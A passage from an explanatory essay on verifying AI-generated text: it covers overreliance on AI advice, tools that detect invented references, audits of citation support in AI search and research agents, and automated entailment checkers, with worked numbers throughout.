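Half of the students saw the word "Verify" with every instruction, but it had no measurable effect on either kind of error. Because it appeared with both right and wrong instructions, it didn't help students tell which ones to check. The notice on many chatbots that they can make mistakes has the same weakness.

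A second person didn't help either, although Skitka had told both members of each pair to monitor the instruments. The copilots also had to solve multiplication problems, which may have distracted them. Another possible reason is that people tend to try less hard when they share a task, and Skitka suggested to Aviation Today that a computer can have the same effect as a human partner. Having two people approve each AI-written report may therefore not double the amount of checking.

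Holding pilots accountable had no significant effect in a study by Mosier and colleagues. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check the automation more and make fewer errors, but this doesn't show that feeling accountable caused the checking, since careful pilots may be more likely to feel that way.

In Shaw and Nave's experiment, paying people for correct answers and giving them feedback raised scores, but wrong advice still lowered them. Feedback worked much better in Jones and colleagues' study, probably because the unhelpful assistants there were wrong every time. If a system is right 98% of the time, feedback would mostly confirm its answers, so it might teach people to check less.

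### Answering first, explanations and highlights

Another approach is to have people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. This is a form of cognitive forcing, or making people think before they can accept advice. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, cite evidence that cognitive forcing reduces overreliance but takes more effort. Users tend to give lower ratings to designs that make them deliberate, according to *Is That Clear?* (2026), so a company that chose features by user satisfaction might well drop them.

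Answering before seeing the AI's advice does not always stop people from accepting its errors. All the physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study answered first, yet they changed 17 of 48 correct answers when CORA was wrong. Participants in the experiments with always-wrong assistants had also answered first. Neither study had a comparison group that saw the advice before answering, so answering first may have prevented some errors. It at least records the person's own view, which makes any disagreement with the AI visible.

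Explanations do little to remedy this because they mostly make people accept more advice, whether it is right or wrong. Mishra and colleagues had 240 people judge used-car prices with advice from an AI system that was right 75% of the time. Some participants also saw separate assessments based on the car's photos and its specifications. People followed the advice more when they saw the two assessments agree, although the advice was no more likely to be correct than when they disagreed. Seeing them disagree didn't change people's decisions.

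Written explanations improved decisions in the same experiment, but only because people accepted more of the AI's advice, whether it was right or wrong. Suppose people choosing between two options accept 80% of correct advice and 60% of wrong advice. If the AI is right 75% of the time, their accuracy is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 70%. If explanations raise both acceptance rates by ten points, accuracy rises to 75%, but people are no better at telling right advice from wrong, and they now accept 70% of the wrong advice. The same explanations would lower accuracy if the AI were wrong more often than right.

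*Is That Clear?* cites earlier research finding that sources can help people reject wrong answers, but the benefit depends on whether readers think the sources support the answer. In Chanda and colleagues' study, physicians rated whether each cited passage supported CORA's answer. They resisted wrong advice in 23 of 25 cases when they thought that no passage supported it, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought that at least one did.

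Supportive-looking passages also raised the adoption of correct advice, from 34% to 77%. The rates of adopting correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice add up to 126% without apparent support and 112% with it, so physicians were, if anything, worse at telling good advice from bad when a citation looked convincing. The numbers of cases are small and the groups were based on the physicians' own ratings, so the study can't prove that the citations caused the difference. *Is That Clear?* cites other research in which questions that prompted users to reason about an answer made them better at spotting flawed claims.

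Highlighting doubtful sentences could direct readers' limited attention to where errors are most likely. Suppose software highlights ten sentences in a 50-sentence text, including four of the five that are false. A reader who checks only those ten does a fifth of the work and can catch four of the five errors.

Readers may assume that an unmarked sentence is safe. The mammography tool similarly marked areas that deserved a closer look, and its users missed more of the cancers that it left unmarked. Cases with more marks also took longer to read, with a median of 25 seconds for cases without any and 34 seconds for cases with four or more. A trial of highlighting in text would therefore need to count both the errors that readers catch in marked sentences and those they miss in unmarked ones.

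## Checking that cited sources exist

A reader who can check only part of a text may want to start with the references, because they are unusually easy to test. Public databases list most scholarly publications, so a reader can usually find out whether a cited work exists without knowing the subject. An invented reference also shows that the authors did not read everything they cite.

### How a lookup works

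The first step is to split the reference into its parts. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) describes a tool that uses a language model to extract the title, authors, venue and year from a reference in any format. The tool then searches Semantic Scholar, a free service that covers more than 200 million papers. Other tools also search Crossref, which holds the records publishers submit when they register DOIs, and OpenAlex, an open index of scholarly works. *CheckIfExist* (2026) presents a free tool that searches all three within seconds.

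The program then has to decide whether the closest record it finds is the same work. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, used a score out of 100:

match score = 60 × title similarity + 20 × author overlap + 20 × year agreement

Title similarity is the number of distinct words the two titles share, divided by the number of distinct words that appear in either title. Naser counted a score of 80 or more as a confirmed match, 65 to 79 as a probable match, and anything lower as no match.

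Take "Comparing scientific abstracts generated by ChatGPT to real abstracts", the 2023 paper by Gao and colleagues. Four ways of citing it would score as follows:

| Reference | Title | Authors | Year | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All details correct | 60 | 20 | 20 | 100 | Confirmed |
| Correct title and year, wrong authors | 60 | 0 | 20 | 80 | Confirmed |
| "Comparing scientific abstracts written by ChatGPT with real abstracts" | 36 | 20 | 20 | 76 | Probable |
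| "Detecting fabricated abstracts in medical journals with ChatGPT" | 9 | 20 | 20 | 49 | No match |

The second reference passes even though it lists the wrong authors. The third fails because two words were changed, though a person would recognise the paper at once.

Someone therefore has to check the low scores by hand. The quickest test is to open the DOI. In the DARU article, at least one DOI led to an unrelated paper. If there is no DOI, the reader can search for the exact title or look through the journal's contents for the cited year.

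Researchers also need a rule for when to call a reference invented. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026), an audit of papers from computational linguistics conferences, counts a reference as invented if no matching work turns up, or if the closest match differs in at least two details such as title, authors, venue or page numbers. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of research on computing education, requires details that are provably false, so a missing author or venue doesn't count. In one group of 904 references, 239 had no title match in Semantic Scholar, but the researchers called a reference invented only after repeated searches by hand had also failed.

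### Why real references fail the lookup

Many real works are missing from the databases, especially books, reports, news articles and papers in languages other than English. Software that reads a PDF may also lose part of a title at a line break or run two references together, and references in some fields leave out titles.

Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tested five free tools on 104 references that they had already checked by hand. Of these, 33 were bad, with problems that ranged from wrong DOIs to works nobody could find. The last column applies the earlier formula for checks that only flag or pass:

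| Tool | Bad references flagged, of 33 | Good references flagged, of 71 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 | 0.73 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 | 0.73 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 | 0.74 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 | 0.49 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 | 0.63 |

HalRef did no better than guessing, possibly because its designers built it for papers in one conference's format. The test is small, and 26 of the bad references came from a single document, so the results may not show which of the top three tools is best.

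RefChecker accepted 36 references, and 35 of them were good, so a pass was strong evidence that a reference was good. A flag was much weaker evidence of a problem. Nearly a third of the references in this test were bad, far more than usual. If its error rates stayed the same in a batch of 1,000 references with ten bad ones, RefChecker would flag all or nearly all of the bad ones along with about 500 good ones.

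More elaborate lookups raise fewer false alarms. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Yin and colleagues matched 95.1% of references on the first pass. They then used a language model to remove entries that were not scholarly works, which cut the unmatched share from 4.9% to 2.33%. Extracting the titles again more carefully cut it to 1.54%, and they looked up the rest in Google Scholar. Most of these remaining references were probably real too, because their estimates of the invented share are below 0.4% for three of the four collections they studied.

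### How many invented references reach the scientific record

Yin and colleagues applied this method to 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from 2020 to 2025. The papers came from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, where researchers post work before peer review, and from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles. Because some real references always fail to match, the researchers did not try to judge each one. They estimated

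invented share = unmatched share now − unmatched share before language models

Suppose 1.0% of references failed to match in 2021 and 1.4% failed in 2025. The researchers would estimate that 0.4% of the 2025 references were invented, though nobody would know which ones. They used a regression for the actual estimates, but the principle is the same.

The unmatched share was fairly stable until late 2022 and rose most steeply from mid-2024. By August 2025, the estimated share of invented references was 0.39% on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central and 1.91% on SSRN, which covers social science, law and the humanities. The estimated total for 2025 is 146,932 invented references, assuming the trends up to August continued to the end of the year.

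This method would also count references that became harder to match after 2022 for other reasons, such as databases being slow to add new papers. But it misses invented references that pair a real title with false details. It also accepts any title that several papers cite, which now includes some invented ones. Yin and colleagues think their figure is very likely too low.

They also used the wording of abstracts to estimate how much AI-assisted writing each arXiv subfield contains. Subfields with more of it had more invented references, and the same pattern held for individual papers. The correlation across subfields was 0.44, which accounts for only about a fifth of the variation, and subfields differ in many other ways. Still, the correlation and the timing together make language models the most plausible main cause.

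Topaz's audit of biomedical papers found far fewer invented references: 4,046, or about one in 24,000 of those checked, according to Badalova and Mayr. Yin and colleagues estimate about one in 370 for PubMed Central. The methods probably explain part of the gap, since Topaz's team checked only references with a DOI or PubMed number and had to confirm each case. The audit also covers 2023, when invented references were rarer. But it found the same trend, with the share of papers containing at least one invented reference rising from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in early 2026.

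Most affected papers contain only a few invented references among many real ones, so spot checks work poorly. Suppose 2 of a paper's 40 references are invented and an editor looks up 5 at random. The chance of finding at least one invented reference is 1 − (35 × 34)/(40 × 39), or 24%. Running all 40 through a tool and looking up the failures by hand is better.

Prestige isn't much help either. The share of invented references was highest in the journals with the least impact and lowest in those with the most, but showed no consistent trend in between. Famous names can even be misleading, since the real researchers named in invented references had on average 69% more publications than the authors in comparable real references.

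Existing review catches few of these references. arXiv's moderators screen submissions but don't set out to check reference lists. The share of references that were invented was 4.5 times as high in the manuscripts they rejected as in those they accepted, so invented references tend to accompany other problems. Even so, Yin and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of invented references passed moderation. They also followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references into journals, and estimate that 85.3% of the invented references remained in the published versions. The true figure would be lower if some of these were real works missing from the databases, because real references would naturally survive.

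Peer reviewers at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference, also missed invented references. Fortune (2026) reports that GPTZero, which sells a reference checker as well as an AI-text detector, analysed more than 4,000 accepted papers and found invented references in at least 53. Each of those papers had gone through three or more reviewers.

### What happens when models supply the references

Naser asked ten language models for papers on about 100 topics in four fields and collected 69,557 references. The models had no web search, so they answered from what they had learned in training. The share of invented references ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

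These figures count every reference with a match score below 80 as invented, which is too strict. Naser had another model search the web for a sample of references. It found that 71 of the 75 with scores from 65 to 79 were real, as were 8 of the 75 with lower scores. With a cutoff of 65, the range is 9.3% to 23.8%, and Kimi K2.5 comes last instead of Haiku 4.5. Applying the sample's results to all the references gives about 17% invented overall, compared with 42% by the strict count.

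Newer models did not always do better. With the looser cutoff, OpenAI's small model improved from 16.7% (GPT-4o-mini) to 9.3% (GPT-5-mini), while Anthropic's worsened from 19.2% (Haiku 3.5) to 22.8% (Haiku 4.5). Naser left out the largest models, so the study is weak evidence about the best ones available now.

Every model invented more references when the prompt asked for recent papers than when it asked for foundational ones. This fits Kalai and colleagues' account of why models make errors about facts that appear rarely in the training text. A classic paper appears in thousands of bibliographies, and a new one in few or none. A reader with little time could check the newest references first.

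Naser also concludes that models invent references only when asked for them, because none appeared in 3,030 answers to prompts that didn't request any. But the instructions for those prompts told the models not to cite specific papers, so the result doesn't show what the models would do without that instruction.

References that several models gave independently were much more likely to be real. Of the titles that at least three of the ten models gave, 95.6% matched a database record. Naser describes this as a 5.8-fold improvement on 16.5%, but that baseline is the match rate for titles that only one model gave. Of all the references the models produced, 58.3% matched. Someone who switches from trusting a single model's list to using titles that at least three models gave would therefore improve from roughly 58% to 96%, a factor of 1.6. They would also lose any real paper that only one or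 two models gave.

Models that search before they answer should invent fewer references, because they can copy the details from a record. Naser expects this but did not test it. OpenEvidence, which searches the medical literature, got full marks for its references in the eye-medicine comparison. That result is consistent with Naser's expectation, but the systems compared also differed in ways other than search.

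Search has not stopped the overall rise in invented references. Yin and colleagues suggest that the steep increase from mid-2024 may reflect the spread of AI search and research assistants that add references automatically. Search could lower the share of references that are invented and still increase their number. If it halves the share but authors let models supply four times as many references, the number of invented ones doubles.

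### Judging a reference by its wording

A program can also spot many invented references without looking anything up. Naser trained a classifier on 27 features of the text, such as the number of authors, the length of the title and the age of the paper. It ranked unmatched references below matched ones with an AUROC of 0.88. For references from models excluded from its training data, the AUROC averaged 0.83.

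No single feature strongly predicted whether a reference would match. The best one, the paper's age, had an AUROC of only 0.62. References that failed to match had fewer authors, and only 5% of them contained "et al.", compared with 22% of those that matched. At these rates, 86% of references with "et al." matched, compared with 53% of those without it and 58% overall, so the absence of "et al." is hardly a warning by itself.

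This check is superficial, like judging an answer by its prose, but it works fairly well, probably because the gap in the model's knowledge also affects the wording. An author list, like a birthday, follows no general pattern. A model that has learned the paper can often reproduce several names, while one that hasn't may stop after one or two plausible ones.

The classifier has weaknesses. Naser trained it on the strict labels, and more than half of the references labelled as invented had scores in the range where nearly all the sampled ones were real. It has therefore partly learned to recognise garbled references rather than invented ones. It was much weaker on some models, with an AUROC of 0.67 for Kimi K2.5. It has also only been tested on lists that came straight from a model. If an author or a journal puts every reference into one style, with "et al." after the first name, the classifier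 loses much of the evidence it uses. It is most useful for deciding which references to look up first.

### Two reports with faulty references

Reports by companies and governments don't usually go through peer review, and their references are often harder to trace. In October 2025 the accounting firm KPMG published *Total Experience*, a report on how companies use AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* checked the report's 45 references and found that 5 accurately named a real source. Another 28 resembled real web pages but had wrong titles, authors or dates, and the remaining 12 were too vague to trace.

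GPTZero has an interest in such findings because it sells the checker it used, but the Financial Times verified the errors. According to Constantin's *KPMG pulled its AI report* (2026), the bank UBS, Britain's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London all said KPMG's account of their AI use was wrong. KPMG withdrew the report. It told the Financial Times that it "takes the accuracy and integrity of its published content seriously" and is reviewing how the report came to be published (Engadget, *A report on the benefits of AI*, 2026).

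Nobody outside KPMG knows how the references went wrong. GPTZero suspects an AI referencing tool, because the same kinds of error appear in most of the list. The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies in a report* suggests careless use of AI search, which would explain why so many of the references resemble real pages. A model working from memory might have invented more of them outright.

The second case is a report on age-verification technology that Australia's communications minister, Anika Wells, published in 2025 to support a ban on social media for children under 16. The Guardian found errors in six references in one chapter, according to Týden.cz's *Ve zprávě k australskému zákazu sítí pro děti jsou vymyšlené citace* (2026). Some of the DOIs led nowhere, and others led to different papers. Opening each DOI would have exposed these errors in a few minutes.

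The Age Check Certification Scheme, the British organisation that wrote the report, at first denied using AI. It later said it had used ChatGPT to rework and shorten some paragraphs, but not to produce the content or references, and that it had always checked that the references were genuine. Most of the report describes the organisation's own tests of the technology, and those results don't depend on the faulty references.

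### What arXiv, journals and courts require

In May 2026, arXiv announced that it would suspend authors for a year if a submission contained "incontrovertible evidence" that they had not checked a language model's output. This evidence includes invented references and comments the model left in the text, such as an offer to make further changes.

arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, explained the details to CERN Courier (2026). An algorithm looks for suspect papers, and readers can report others. arXiv holds all co-authors responsible, unless someone added them without their consent. After the year is over, some authors must first get their work through peer review elsewhere, typically for three submissions. The librarian Aaron Tay describes a stricter version, in which this applies to everything the author submits after the ban.

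Research integrity experts welcomed the rule but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). The estimate that 78.8% of invented references pass moderation predates the announcement, so it can't show whether the rule works. Requiring incontrovertible evidence protects authors whose real sources are missing from the databases, but it also means arXiv has to confirm each case by hand.

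Some conferences now also act on invented references. Badalova and Mayr report that the organisers of ACL 2026, a computational linguistics conference, found references to non-existent works in more than 100 papers they had already accepted, and issued a statement on rejecting papers for this reason. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals adopt, has long told authors to verify references against the original source or a database such as PubMed, which would prevent most cases if authors did it. Enforcement can be slow, as the DARU article shows.

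United States federal courts also relied on an existing rule. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, lawyers who sign a filing certify that they have made a reasonable inquiry into the law it relies on. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York judge used this rule to fine two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented.

### Real sources that don't support the claim

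Looking up a source can show that it exists, but not that it supports the sentence that cites it. Yin and colleagues think real references that don't support the claim are more common than invented references, and harder to detect.

GPTZero's investigators also compared claims in the KPMG report with the 33 sources they could trace. They judged that 12 supported the claim, 7 supported it in part and 14 did not. Five of the 33 were cited accurately, and only one of those fully supported its claim, compared with 11 of the 28 with garbled references. Five is too few for a firm comparison, but an accurate citation did not guarantee that the source fully supported the claim.

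One of the five was the article cited for UBS, a FinTech Magazine piece about the bank's use of a Microsoft AI platform. The article exists under the title that KPMG gave, so it would pass a lookup. According to GPTZero, it doesn't describe AI agents, and UBS called KPMG's account of its AI use "factually incorrect".

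## Checking that sources support the claims

A source can be a real page with a working link and still not support the sentence that cites it, as was true of many sources in the KPMG report. A person or a program has to compare each claim with its source to find these cases. This takes longer than a lookup, though software can now do much of the comparing.

### Citation precision and citation recall

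Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, used two measures that later audits have adapted:

citation precision = citations that support their sentence / all citations

citation recall = sentences that their citations fully support / all sentences that state a fact

Suppose an answer has ten factual sentences, and six of them have one citation each. If five of those citations fully support their sentences, precision is 5/6, or 83%, but recall is only 5/10, or 50%. Neither number is much use alone, because a system can get high precision by citing rarely and high recall by citing many pages for every sentence.

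Some citations support only part of a sentence. For example, "Cycling improves heart health and lowers cholesterol" may cite one page about heart health and another about cholesterol. Liu and colleagues count both citations as correct, because together they support the whole sentence and neither does so alone.

They put 1,450 questions to four early search engines that wrote answers, and 34 people compared the answers with the cited pages. On average, recall was 51.5% and precision 74.5%. The same people rated how useful each answer seemed:

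| System | Recall | Precision | Usefulness, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% | 4.34 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% | 4.48 |
| Perplexity | 68.7% | 72.7% | 4.56 |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% | 4.62 |

YouChat's answers seemed the most useful and had the worst citations. Across the four systems, the correlation between usefulness and citation precision was −0.96, but this comes from only four points, and the usefulness ratings differ by less than 0.3. It also can't show whether, within a single system, answers that seem more useful have worse citations.

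Liu and colleagues think copying explains the pattern. When they asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied statements about biological evolution from the pages it cited. The citations supported those statements, but the statements didn't answer the question.

### Audits of newer systems

Google now places AI Overviews, which are summaries with links, above many search results. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) collected 7,583 of them in March and April 2026 and split them into 98,020 claims. The cited pages supported 89.0% of the claims, did not mention 7.0%, contradicted 2.7%, and disagreed with each other about 1.4%. One overview described the Artemis II mission as orbiting the Moon, while a cited page explained that it would loop around the Moon without entering orbit.

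The 11.0% figure for unsupported claims is probably too high. The researchers' software did not read social media or video pages. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the figure would fall to about 5.3%. Weather pages had also often changed by the time the software fetched them, so it marked as unsupported some forecasts that may have been right when Google gave them.

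An overview contains about 13 claims on average, so even a low share of unsupported claims affects many answers. In this audit, 58% of the overviews had at least one unsupported claim. This helps explain why another test of AI Overviews seems so much worse. The startup Oumi ran that test for The New York Times, whose report the Miami Herald reprinted as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* Of the overviews from 4,326 searches in February 2026, 91% were accurate, but the links did not fully support 56% of the accurate ones. About 51% of all the answers were therefore accurate without full support, and 40% were accurate with it.

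Four months earlier, 85% of the answers had been accurate, and 37% of those had lacked full support. Google's answers had since become more accurate, but their links fully supported a smaller share of the accurate ones. Google objects that the test questions contain errors and don't resemble real searches, and Oumi used AI to do the checking. Still, the two trends are a reminder that an unsupported claim may be true, even though the reader can't confirm it from the links.

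Support is often weaker in long reports from research agents, which run many searches and combine the results. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested 14 models on 130 research questions. For each citation they checked whether the link worked, whether the page was on the right topic and whether it supported the claim. Four of the models show the range:

| Model | Link works | Right topic | Supports the claim |
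|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

Checking that the links in these reports open is almost useless, because nearly all of them open whether or not the claim is supported. Glancing at the page's topic isn't much better.

Onweller and colleagues also varied how many searches and other tool calls an agent could make. As the limit rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and the pages were still on topic. The researchers suspect that the models mix up facts when they draw on too many pages. An agent that looks more thorough may therefore have worse citations.

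The method was strict, since a citation at the end of a passage had to support all the uncited sentences before it, and uncertain cases counted as failures. Other audits have reported higher rates of support. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites one that found support for 78% of citations from OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% from Claude with search. Different definitions of support may explain some of the gap. The citation precision test in *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), for instance, accepts a source that supports only some of a statement's key points. Each audit can rank the systems it tests, but percentages from audits with different rules aren't comparable.

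Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, traced where claims stop being supported by their sources in three open-source research systems. In these systems, several AI agents search, take notes and pass them to an agent that assembles the report. Agents that summarized one document at a time made mistakes in 1% to 15% of the sampled sentences. One agent that summarized all of a search's results together made mistakes in 62%.

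In Nvidia's AI-Q, the agent that assembled the final reports introduced 85% of their errors. About 31% of these were hallucinations, and the rest were citation mistakes, such as leaving out a source the agent had used. Many of the unsupported sentences therefore agreed with the agent's notes, but a reader with only the finished report can't tell which ones.

### Citations raise trust, and few people open them

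A citation affects readers even if they never look at it. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot their own questions and rate their trust in each answer. Each answer came with zero, one or five citations. For some participants, the citations were random links from other people's questions.

Participants trusted answers more when they had citations, but five citations raised trust no more than one did. Random citations also raised trust, though less than relevant ones, and this advantage disappeared when participants checked them. Answers with checked random citations averaged 7.55 out of 10 for trust, compared with 7.73 for answers without citations. But participants checked citations for only 193 of 1,976 answers (9.8%). Checking meant hovering over the citation number to see the web address, so the study doesn't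 show how many people read the cited page.

In a larger experiment, Li and Aral (2025, *Human Trust in AI Search*) showed AI search answers to a representative sample of US adults. Adding reference links to the same text raised trust, and invented or broken links raised it as much as valid ones. Ding and colleagues' random links may have done worse because many were visibly about something else, while an invented link can look right.

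Outside experiments, people open very few of the sources AI cites. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, analyzed the March 2025 browsing of 900 US adults. People clicked on a cited source in about 1% of their visits to pages with an AI Overview. The count includes only the first three sources in each overview, and many people may have wanted only a quick answer.

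People may rarely check references even when asked to judge accuracy. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to evaluate the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots, but didn't mention references. Even with ChatGPT, where the students used references most, the click rate was only about 12%. The sample is tiny, but these students had more reason to check than most people do.

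### How software checks a claim against its source

Software can compare every claim with its source in four steps. Suppose a chatbot gives this answer, with a citation after each sentence: "The trial enrolled 1,200 patients over sixty. The drug reduced deaths by 20%. It also prevents strokes. Regulators approved it in 2024."

The first step is to split the answer into single claims that make sense on their own. For example, "It also prevents strokes" becomes "The drug prevents strokes". A sentence that makes two claims becomes two items, because one claim may be true and the other false.

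The second step is to find the relevant passage in the cited source. A program can cut the source into short passages and pick those closest in meaning to the claim. If the model can take in long texts, the program can skip this selection, as Xu and colleagues did by giving their model the full text of every cited page.

The third step tests for entailment, the relation in which one text, if true, makes another true. Cherif (2026), in *HalluScan*, describes the usual setup: the source is the premise, the claim is the hypothesis, and a model decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. For the four claims, the results might be:

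| Claim | Best passage in the cited source | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The trial enrolled 1,200 patients over sixty | "We enrolled 1,200 patients aged 61 to 85" | Supported |
| The drug reduced deaths by 20% | "Deaths were 20% lower in the drug group than in the placebo group" | Supported |
| The drug prevents strokes | "The drug may lower the risk of stroke" | Source is weaker |
| Regulators approved the drug in 2024 | Nothing about approval | Not supported |

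The error in the third claim is the easiest for a hurried reader to miss. The source is real and about strokes, but "may lower the risk" doesn't mean "prevents".

The last step is to combine the verdicts into a score. Under strict entailment, two of the four claims have support, so the answer scores 50%. A scheme that gives credit for weaker support might score it 75%. If one unsupported claim fails the whole answer, the score is zero. Anyone comparing two checkers needs to know which rule each one uses.

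### Small checkers and large models

The entailment test can run on a large general-purpose model or on a small one built for the job. MiniCheck (2024) is a well-known family of small checkers. *GauntletScore* (2026) reports that training on artificial examples was enough for a small MiniCheck model to match GPT-4.

Researchers usually compare checkers on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of eleven datasets in which people have labelled whether a document supports a claim. The score is balanced accuracy, the average of two rates: the share of supported claims the checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims it rejects. For a check that only accepts or rejects, this is the same number as the AUROC, so 50% is guessing. *ThinknCheck* (2026) gives these results:

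| Checker | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| ThinknCheck, 1 billion parameters | 78.1% |
| MiniCheck, 7 billion parameters | 77.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 77.2% |
| GPT-4o | 75.9% |
| GPT-4 | 75.3% |

The large models in this table are old, but a newer comparison also came out close. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026) tested Jev, a dedicated checker that gives a verdict without writing text, against a current frontier model, Astra. On 495 claims, Jev scored 73.3% and Astra 73.8%, a statistical tie. MiniCheck scored only 61.6% on the same test, far below its published 75.0%. That gap is too large to be chance, so the setup or the choice of claims probably put MiniCheck at a disadvantage.

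Small checkers can be much cheaper. *GauntletScore* cites one that scored about 2.9 points lower than a frontier model at about 1/64 of the price. On 1,000 claims, half of them unsupported, that means about 29 more wrong verdicts. A publisher could reasonably accept this for a first pass over a large archive, but perhaps not for a drug leaflet.

At these scores, either kind of checker is useful for sorting claims but can't certify that a claim is supported. A checker that gets 78% right on both supported and unsupported claims is about as good as Check A in the worked test on 1,000 answers. If 10% of the claims are unsupported, an editor who reviews only the flagged claims finds most of the unsupported ones with about a quarter of the work of reviewing every claim, but about 3% of the claims that pass are still unsupported.

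Small checkers can do much worse on specialist text. On SciFact, a set of scientific claims, *ThinknCheck* reports 50.0% for MiniCheck, no better than guessing, and 64.7% for its own model. *FISCAL* (2025) reports that MiniCheck judged 59% of financial claims correctly, and 63% after further training on financial examples. In *PremiseCheck* (2026), which looked for factual errors in peer reviewers' comments, MiniCheck had an AUROC of only about 0.6 on whole comments. A model with 27 billion parameters scored about nine points lower than GPT-5.5 on the same task.

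A larger model isn't always the better judge, however. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) gave several models 300 claims with fixed evidence. A model with 9 billion parameters judged 186 of them correctly, while a 27-billion-parameter model from the same family judged 156 correctly. The larger model was more cautious, answering "not enough information" more often (151 times, compared with 93) and recognizing fewer of the 105 supported claims (44, compared with 72). Someone who mainly wants to avoid approving bad claims might still prefer it.

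### Where automatic checks go wrong

Errors can enter at every step. When Xu and colleagues had people review their claim splitter, only 24 of 1,379 claims were faulty, and half of those didn't make sense on their own. The bigger problem was that the splitter had missed 273 facts, or about one in six, so the checker couldn't test them.

The program may also read the wrong text because it picks an unhelpful passage, stops at a paywall or fetches a page that has since changed. Even the right passage can mislead out of context. For example, a sentence about "the treatment group" may refer to a different trial from the one in the claim. Hirsch and colleagues found that 4% to 6% of the excerpts two of the research systems took from web pages had lost necessary context.

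Numbers and dates are hard to check because a small difference can make a claim false. *From Faithfulness to Correctness* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an answer saying that George Orwell wrote *1984* in 1949. The supporting document gives 1949 as the year of publication, but Orwell had written the book in 1948. A checker that relies on overlap would accept the claim because the title and year both match.

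Negation causes similar trouble. "The drug did not reduce deaths in younger patients" shares almost every word with the opposite claim, so a search for text similar to that claim will find it, and the entailment test then has to detect the contradiction. Claims that something is absent are even harder to check. One AI Overview contained the claim that there was no record of Yo-Yo Ma's induction into the Classical Music Hall of Fame, although it linked to the organization's list of 165 inductees, which included him. To check such a claim, the software has to go through the whole list.

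Disagreement between sources is another weak point. In the 300-claim test, the 9-billion-parameter model was right on only 7 of the 45 claims with conflicting evidence.

People don't always agree on whether a source supports a claim either, which limits how well anyone can measure these checkers. Hirsch and colleagues' automatic verdicts matched the final human labels for 76% of 50 sentences. Xu and colleagues got 98 matches out of 100, but their reviewers only had to judge a claim against passages they were given, while Hirsch and colleagues' reviewers also had to decide whether each sentence had all the citations it needed.

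Even a perfect entailment checker would approve a false claim if the source made the same claim. Thomas Germain, a technology journalist, published a blog post saying he had won an invented hot-dog-eating championship in South Dakota. A day later, Google ranked him first among competitive-eating technology journalists and cited the win, according to the Miami Herald. The blog post supported the claim, so its citation precision was perfect.

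*Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey, cites a study in which only 71% to 86% of the sources that AI assistants used were credible, depending on the assistant and topic. Xu and colleagues found that the quality of the cited sources was largely unrelated to the share of claims that were supported.

### Checking by hand

To check a claim by hand, a reader can open the source, search for the claim's key name or number, and read the surrounding sentences. They can then check whether the source makes the point as strongly as the claim does, and whether it is about the same people, place and year. This often takes less than a minute on a web page. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) points out that a video can take far longer. It found that between 1 in 25 and 1 in 5 claims lacked support in the cited video, depending on the subject and the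 strictness of the test.

Checking whether a source is right usually requires leaving the page. Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew, in *Lateral Reading and the Nature of Expertise* (2019), watched ten professional fact-checkers, ten historians and 25 Stanford students judge unfamiliar websites. The fact-checkers soon opened new tabs to see what others wrote about a site. The historians and students tended to stay on the site, where official-looking logos and domain names often misled them. The fact-checkers reached better conclusions in much less time. The groups were small and differed in other ways too, but looking up what others say about a site is an easy habit to copy.

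In one case from Oumi's test, Google gave 1987 as the year Bob Marley's home became a museum. Of its three links, one had no date, one was inexact, and the third, a Wikipedia page, gave both 1986 and 1987. Looking beyond those links would have settled the year, because a Jamaican newspaper had reported the opening the day after it happened, in May 1986. A second source helps only if it is independent, since five pages that copied the same mistake are no better evidence than one.

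Few people will do this for every claim in a long text, so many check a handful. If they choose the claims at random,
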